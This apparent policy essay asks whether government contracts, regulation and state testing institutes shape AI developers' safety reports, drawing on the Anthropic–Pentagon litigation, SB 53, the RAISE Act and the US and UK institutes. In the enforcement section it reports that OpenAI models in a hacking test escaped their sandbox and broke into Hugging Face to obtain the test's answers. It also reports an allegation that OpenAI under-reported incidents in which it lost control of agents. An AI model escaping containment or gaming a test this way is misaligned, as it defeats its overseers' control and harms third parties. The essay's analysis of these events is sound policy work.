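Exclusion threatened much larger sums. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises the evidence. Anthropic feared that a full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its income from defence contractors and similar clients by at least half. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

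Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking the courts for urgent protection. The federal appeals court in Washington described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the year, but Lin had suspended most of the measures within a month, so the growth doesn't show what a complete ban would have cost.

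### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using dedicated models called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the usage policy for these models allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting.

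In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. During the talks, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay and a newspaper interview for firm limits on AI in surveillance and weapons.

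Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential.

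Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal paperwork came on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on the latest draft of a contract.

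Anthropic's rivals took the business. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes, but that its safeguards would keep its models from directing autonomous weapons or carrying out mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. A few days before the ban, Axios had reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June, during a separate clash between Anthropic and the government over export controls, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

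### The reasons on each side

In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's case, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. According to him, Anthropic had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Commanders have reason to avoid equipment whose maker may object to how they use it. Hegseth and Trump argued that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights.

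Anthropic replied that it had no such control. It gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The two limits were only written terms, and the company could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. Its main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Amodei argued that a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans too little, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

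Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reviewed the designations separately.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Designation | Struck down, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld, 2–1 |
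| Claim that the government punished Anthropic's speech | Accepted | Rejected |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but found that it had gone much further and wanted to make a public example of a critic. The majority in Washington thought it reasonable to exclude a company that refused the Pentagon's terms. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

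On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

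### Terms, speech and safety reports

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic over its terms of use, since Hegseth set a deadline and named the penalty. But a customer who wants a product without restrictions isn't asking the seller to hide anything, and Anthropic could have accepted the clause without changing any system card.

The courts disagree on whether the government also punished Anthropic for its public statements. Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's own explanation, because Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the quarrel became public. The government answered that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if speech were the problem.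 Lin thought the continued talks supported Anthropic, because they suggested that the Pentagon would have been willing to make a deal after publicly punishing the company.

If Lin is right, the government did to Anthropic roughly what Hungarian and Turkish governments did to critical publishers, and other companies could learn from the example. Trade associations told her court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Even so, employees of OpenAI and Google openly supported Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed a brief on its side.

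Of these, only pressure on safety reports would count as capture in the relevant sense, and there is no direct evidence of it. In Lin's account of the undisputed facts, the Pentagon never asked Anthropic to change a system card, drop a test or hold back a result. The statements that angered officials were about policy. Anthropic also kept publishing bad news about its models, including the system card that raised its estimate of misalignment risk.

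Competition, the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause development, explains the change better than Pentagon pressure does. The timing looks suspicious, because Anthropic published the revised safety policy on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. But the Pentagon had not asked for that change, and two days later Anthropic refused what the Pentagon had asked for. A company trying to appease Hegseth would more likely have agreed to his demands and left the pledge in place.

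Government contracts could still affect safety reports in two ways. The first is through test results that bear on a use the government wants. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Such findings help a developer that refuses military work and embarrass one that accepts it. A developer that has agreed to supply models for autonomous weapons therefore has a reason not to test how often they pick the wrong target, or not to publish the results.

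A developer's candour could also become a reason to exclude it. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later voted against Anthropic. System cards contain some of the most detailed public descriptions of unpredictable behaviour, so a government looking for reasons to reject a supplier could quote them. Michael's memo, as Lin describes it, did not quote them, and in her court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. But if any model's unpredictability can justify a ban, the developer that documents it most thoroughly gives the government the most material to quote.

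Anthropic's break with the Pentagon resembles the 2015 quarrel between Simicska and Orbán, after which Simicska's paper covered more corruption. If government business had been softening Anthropic's safety reports, they should have become harsher after February 2026 compared with OpenAI's. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the result would be hard to interpret because Anthropic still had a lot to lose. The government was discussing the use of Anthropic's new Mythos model even while defending the ban in court. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company and gave national security customers substantial free help.

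### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its October registration document that its views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Nolan reports that the company also said its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

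The warning shows that Anthropic's management sees a link between what the company says about safety and what it earns, like a newspaper editor who knows that criticism loses the paper advertising. But at least in public, Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Its conduct is consistent with that. In a 2025 statement, Amodei said that Anthropic would continue to advocate a national standard for AI and defended its support for a California law on safety disclosure. The company was still calling for stricter limits on AI after the government had punished it.

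Like the prospectus's other warnings, this one is weaker evidence than it sounds. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely warn about changes in policy. Anthropic's warning stands out mainly because what it warned about had already happened.

A company's public defiance of a government is also weak evidence of how it drafts its system cards. A chief executive who refuses a minister's demand gains respect from staff and some customers, but an employee can remove an awkward paragraph about military use without public reward or any risk, because no outsider will know.

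### Models the public cannot see

Governments may use versions of a model that differ from those in the published reports. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others, but it published no separate system card for them. The California court record describes several differences between Claude Gov and the commercial version.

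| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
| What Anthropic can see | Activity that its safeguards detect | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Usage policy | More restrictive | Allows, for example, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection |

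The safeguards described in a commercial system card therefore apply only partly to Claude Gov. There are sensible reasons for the differences. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A public health agency presumably needs to ask about dangerous diseases, and an intelligence agency needs to read about weapons. But a version that refuses less is also more dangerous if someone misuses it, and there are no published tests of it.

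Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The Pentagon can therefore learn about a model's faults without relying on the public system card. This removes one of the checks on capture, because a patron with its own test results would not be misled by a flattering public report.

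Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude Gov or how the model responds, so it knows less about this model in use than about its commercial ones. Its risk reports are supposed to cover every model it has deployed, but for Claude Gov it would have to rely on its own tests before delivery and whatever the Pentagon chose to share. Anthropic's policy also allows it to withhold material from outside reviewers where the law requires, and the law restricts access to classified information. A reviewer without a security clearance could therefore approve a risk report without having seen the evidence about Anthropic's military models.

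Courts can force some of this information to be made public. Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov's safeguards comes from sworn statements that Anthropic filed when it sued the Pentagon, its customer. OpenAI, Google and xAI have had no such dispute with the Pentagon, and no comparable court record exists for the models they supply.

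## Regulation: who decides what must be disclosed

Orbán's government took over Hungary's media regulator and used it against critical outlets. Stigler and later economists worried more about the opposite, an industry winning over its regulator and getting the rules it wants. Either could affect what AI developers publish about safety. A developer may be nervous about publishing alarming results if officials can block its model. Developers with influence over lawmakers may also secure rules so loose that a thin report complies. The evidence that developers have shaped the rules is much stronger than the evidence that any government has used rules to change a safety report.

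### What developers must publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its main duties, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which they can do in a system card.

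The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. A system card's chapters on honesty or ordinary harmful requests mostly fall outside this definition, so a developer could shorten them without breaking the rule on reports.

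The developer still chooses the tests and the thresholds. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company that tests a model half-heartedly and summarises the result accurately could therefore comply. Companies must obey their frameworks, which makes their voluntary promises legally binding but also gives them a reason to promise less. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to list the changes, which was the weakness Zhu found in the developers' own explanations.

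SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike securities law, this ban doesn't depend on whether an investor would care. The law appears to leave one gap, because companies only have to report assessments made under the framework. If staff ran an extra test on their own initiative and it went badly, the company could leave it out unless the omission made the rest of the report misleading.

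Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what type of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could then check whether a redaction concealed a security weakness or something embarrassing to the developer.

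SB 53 has two exceptions that favour the federal government. The government's lawful activities don't count as a catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A Pentagon contract with a broad secrecy clause could therefore override the duty to publish. A patron could legally use such a contract to reduce what a safety report discloses, though no case of this is known.

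Employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the authorities have some protection from retaliation. If an employee proves that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for instance, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, such as safety testers, qualify. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A communications manager who watched an executive delete a test result probably isn't covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

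New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's publication duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no whistleblower section. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add to what developers must report or publish, so officials could ask for fuller reports without a new law. Developers fund the office through compulsory payments, so they can't capture it by threatening to withhold money.

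New York, unlike California, will also require developers to disclose who owns them. A privately held developer has to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one only has to name those with at least 50%. OpenAI would presumably have to name Microsoft, while Anthropic, now that it is publicly traded, would not have to name Amazon or Google.

In the European Union, developers report mostly to officials. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time they release it in Europe. They must publish a summary only if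 that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta refused.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| For the public | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | A summary, where necessary |
| For officials only | Serious incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
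| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes, while 3% of a year's sales would be about $2 billion. The American fines are too small to make a large developer publish something that would lose it a major customer, although a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and force it to hand over documents.

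### What only officials see

The confidential reports cover some of the most important evidence. Developers usually use their newest models internally before releasing them to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. California requires developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the schedule.

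Secrecy may make these reports franker, because a developer can admit a fault without informing competitors or alarming customers. It also means that if officials do nothing, few people will know. California may share incident reports with legislators and the federal government, but its list of documents that may be shared doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk. New York can share both. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.

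Disclosure rules for AI developers, like other disclosure duties, may lead a company to examine itself less closely. Arnold and Llerena, of the research institute LawAI, argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that lawmakers can limit this danger by setting a minimum standard for risk assessments.

### The first tests of enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if the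 model could also work independently for long periods, and OpenAI's tests suggested it could not.

OpenAI had set out this reading in the model's system card. It thus used one safety report to explain what another required, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range independence. The attorney general's office, the only body that can sue under SB 53, would not say whether it was investigating.

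In July, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious event. Models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. Yet a state emergency official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

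Arnold and Llerena explain how an attack like this could fall outside the law. California, New York and Illinois, the third state with such a law, define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as death or injury, on a scale that the attack didn't reach. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception must also happen outside a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's models may have met some of these conditions, but it is much less clear that they met all. An official often can't tell whether a model was deceptive without the kind of information that a report is supposed to provide.

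On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which provides for penalties of $2,500 per violation, and public nuisance law, both of which are much older than SB 53.

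If the numbers are right, OpenAI left out about two-thirds of the incidents, which would be a large and well-documented case of selective disclosure. The company may have had reasons to consider some incidents too minor to publish, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. The complaint, as Xinhua describes it, doesn't suggest that an investor, cloud partner or government wanted the other incidents kept quiet. The case does suggest that investigators can obtain information that publication rules don't bring out. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company and its models, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. The office was separately monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

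### How developers shaped the rules

California nearly had a stricter law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the dangers hypothetical, and Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, left the audits out of SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 was weakened further after industry lobbying.

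New York's bill also became milder before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

These changes affect safety reports because an outside auditor might have found what a developer left out. But lobbying followed by a weaker law doesn't prove capture. Some legislators sincerely believed that the risks were remote or that Congress should deal with them. Two of the eight who signed the letter to Newsom, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Some industry money also goes to supporters of regulation. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI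 have provided hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of Wiener's campaign for Congress.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 experts on American AI policy how companies influence it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and the terms they use. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

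Agenda-setting seems likely in this field because developers know more about their models than anyone else. A lawmaker deciding which tests to require will probably start with the tests that developers already run. SB 53 does something similar when it requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The interviews can't establish how strong this influence is, because the seventeen people interviewed, all from one country's policy world, described what they believed companies were doing. Fifteen of them believed that companies were engaged in agenda-setting, but this doesn't show that it changed any particular law.

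*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which industry might capture AI regulation and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument accompanying them, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

The number of instances depends heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture and shared them in a private forum. These averaged about 3.2 instances each. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits, and averaged about 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The real frequency could be higher than either figure, since lobbying usually happens without reporters present, or the forum's members may have been good at finding stories about it.

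Two people read each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled the final labels by discussion. The definition of capture is also very broad, and includes exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright. Breaking copyright law doesn't mean a company has captured the regulator, which may still take it to court. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list of mechanisms is more useful than their total, because it gives investigators specific things to look for, such as private meetings and officials who take jobs in the industry.

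Some people who work on AI policy go on to jobs at developers or regulators, although these moves are hard to interpret. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. After finishing their work on the report but before it was published, one of its writers joined Anthropic, another joined the state office that receives developers' reports, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. Developers and regulators both need people who understand the law, and there are few of them. But an official who may later want a job at a developer has a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

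The industry's position has also changed. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wanted the rules to cover models still in training or testing. OpenAI defined the incidents to monitor as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

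That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that sabotaged research inside OpenAI without affecting anyone else. Developers can influence a rule by helping to write it as well as by fighting it. A large company can also afford compliance more easily than a small competitor. Even so, OpenAI was asking for more oversight of itself at an embarrassing time, and the simplest explanation may be that the attack had frightened people there too.

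### The power to stop a release

The federal government has put more pressure on model releases than on safety reports. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

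The security case for such a power is serious. Export controls exist to keep technology with military uses away from hostile states, and a model that can find unknown flaws in software has such uses. If agencies see the model early, they can repair the most important systems before attackers have the same tool. The Hugging Face attack, a few weeks after Anthropic's models returned, showed that a developer may fail to contain its own model even before release. Officials also have reason to keep some findings secret, since explaining exactly why they stopped a model could reveal to an enemy what the model can do.

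The same power could discourage candour, just as the threat of losing government contracts could. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models. One tests hacking ability thoroughly and publishes a high score, while the other tests lightly and publishes a lower one. An official with a few days to decide would have stronger documented grounds for stopping the first developer's model. Its competitors would notice, and might test less or move their worst results into a confidential briefing. The government's own tests reduce the risk that officials are misled, but the public might still not learn the truth.

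Discretion also makes favours easy to grant. A minister who steers advertising to a friendly newspaper has to spend money, while an official can clear one company's model in three days and another's in thirty at almost no cost. Each extra day matters to a developer whose rivals are about to release something better. In Besley and Prat's terms, τ would be very low, especially if the official never has to explain the difference. Such decisions are hard to challenge in the United States because the law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not release information about how its framework worked.

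The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, so the choice of Anthropic looks suspicious. But OpenAI, which had just taken over some of Anthropic's Pentagon business, also had to hold back a model, so the government was not restraining only its critics. It did treat the two companies differently, giving one a legal order and the other a request. One model may have been more dangerous, or one company may have cooperated more readily, but outsiders can't tell which without the government's reasons.

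There is no sign so far that developers have stopped reporting dangerous abilities. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks by itself, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model. Such an announcement might attract an export order, but OpenAI may have judged that officials would find out anyway, or that frankness would make them trust it more.

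The federal government could also weaken safety reports by removing the state laws that require them. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. Brundage, quoted by The Next Web, recalled that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. When a government and an industry both want fewer state rules, neither needs to capture the other.

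### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI by early December 2026, none of which has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to publish the reports that California and New York require.

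Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would submit their evidence as part of an application, as drug companies do with trial results. Applicants want to persuade the regulator, so the quality of the evidence would depend on how much the regulator could demand and check. Approval would at least give officials a regular procedure, which the June export order lacked.

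Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would keep more control over how they test and describe their models, as they do under SB 53. But a regulator that can block a model without having to apply a fixed standard can also more easily reward a company it likes.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to change how safety reports are made. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see embarrassing tests left out of the published report. Bank supervisors have long worked in a similar way, and critics worry that examiners who spend years inside a bank come to see things as its managers do. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers a stronger reason to look for faults,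 though their lawyers might advise them to write less down. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

All three proposals would place the new regulator in the department that stopped Anthropic's models in June, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. The head of Hungary's media authority had a nine-year term, which protected Orbán's appointee from the voters as well as from the government. Control of a regulator inside a cabinet department would pass to each new president, but the regulator would have little protection from a president who wanted a particular model approved or stopped.

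## Government testing institutes as the counterpart of state media

A public broadcaster has to report on the politicians who control its future. It can do so honestly only if those politicians have limited power over its leaders and budget, and tolerate programmes they dislike. The American and British governments run institutes that test AI models. The same conditions affect how much the public can rely on what those institutes publish, and on what developers publish about the institutes' tests.

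### What protects a public broadcaster

Snezana Green, a lawyer at the Media Development Investment Fund, which finances independent news outlets, notes that people often treat the BBC as the benchmark. The British government appoints the BBC's chair and sets the licence fee that households pay. But a royal charter guarantees its independence for about ten years at a time, and its journalists regularly embarrass ministers. Hungary's state broadcaster had no such protection under Orbán, because the Media Authority controlled its senior appointments, money and programmes.

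After winning Poland's 2015 election, the Law and Justice party bypassed the existing regulator, whose independence the law protected, by creating a second one, the National Media Council. Parliament, where the party had a majority, chose three of the council's five members. The council took over part of the old regulator's power to appoint the public broadcasters' boards. Green writes that the broadcasters' key staff were soon gone and that some journalists with 20 years' service lost their jobs.

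Formal guarantees are therefore weak evidence of independence. Dragomir cites a 2025 survey of eight EU countries in which most countries' public media remained vulnerable despite legal safeguards. A government's reaction to an unwelcome report is better evidence.

### The American and British institutes

Both governments set up their institutes in 2023 without legislation. A minister can therefore rename an institute or change its priorities without a vote.

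| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name from 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Security Institute |
| Parent body | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
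| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |

The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes in 2025. The British government said in February that its institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on freedom of speech. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, so the ministry that houses the institute also wants help from a company the institute tests.

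The American change in June went further. NIST now describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing, and as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. A body with that remit has a reason to avoid embarrassing American companies, even if nobody tells it to.

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By October, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though some other agencies still use the old term.

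Directors of the US center for AI safety have had little job security. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the White House's science and technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department,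 which is plausible for an agency that helps decide what happens to a model before its release. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

The American centre would benefit from more money. The British institute's budget is roughly eight times as large, which lets it hire more testers but doesn't protect it from ministers' influence, since the money comes from the government. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that the company neither expects the centre to be hostile nor opposes all government testing.

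The clearest sign of political control is the restriction on what the American centre may publish. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too broad, because the centre still publishes advice on testing. Later that month it released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the help a model gives people attempting a task. However, the centre's test results have become much harder to see.

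National security may justify the halt, but the order also keeps unflattering results about American models from the public. The order influences the government's own reports rather than a developer's, and no evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding.

### What the centre published about DeepSeek

In September 2025 the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

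The best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average.

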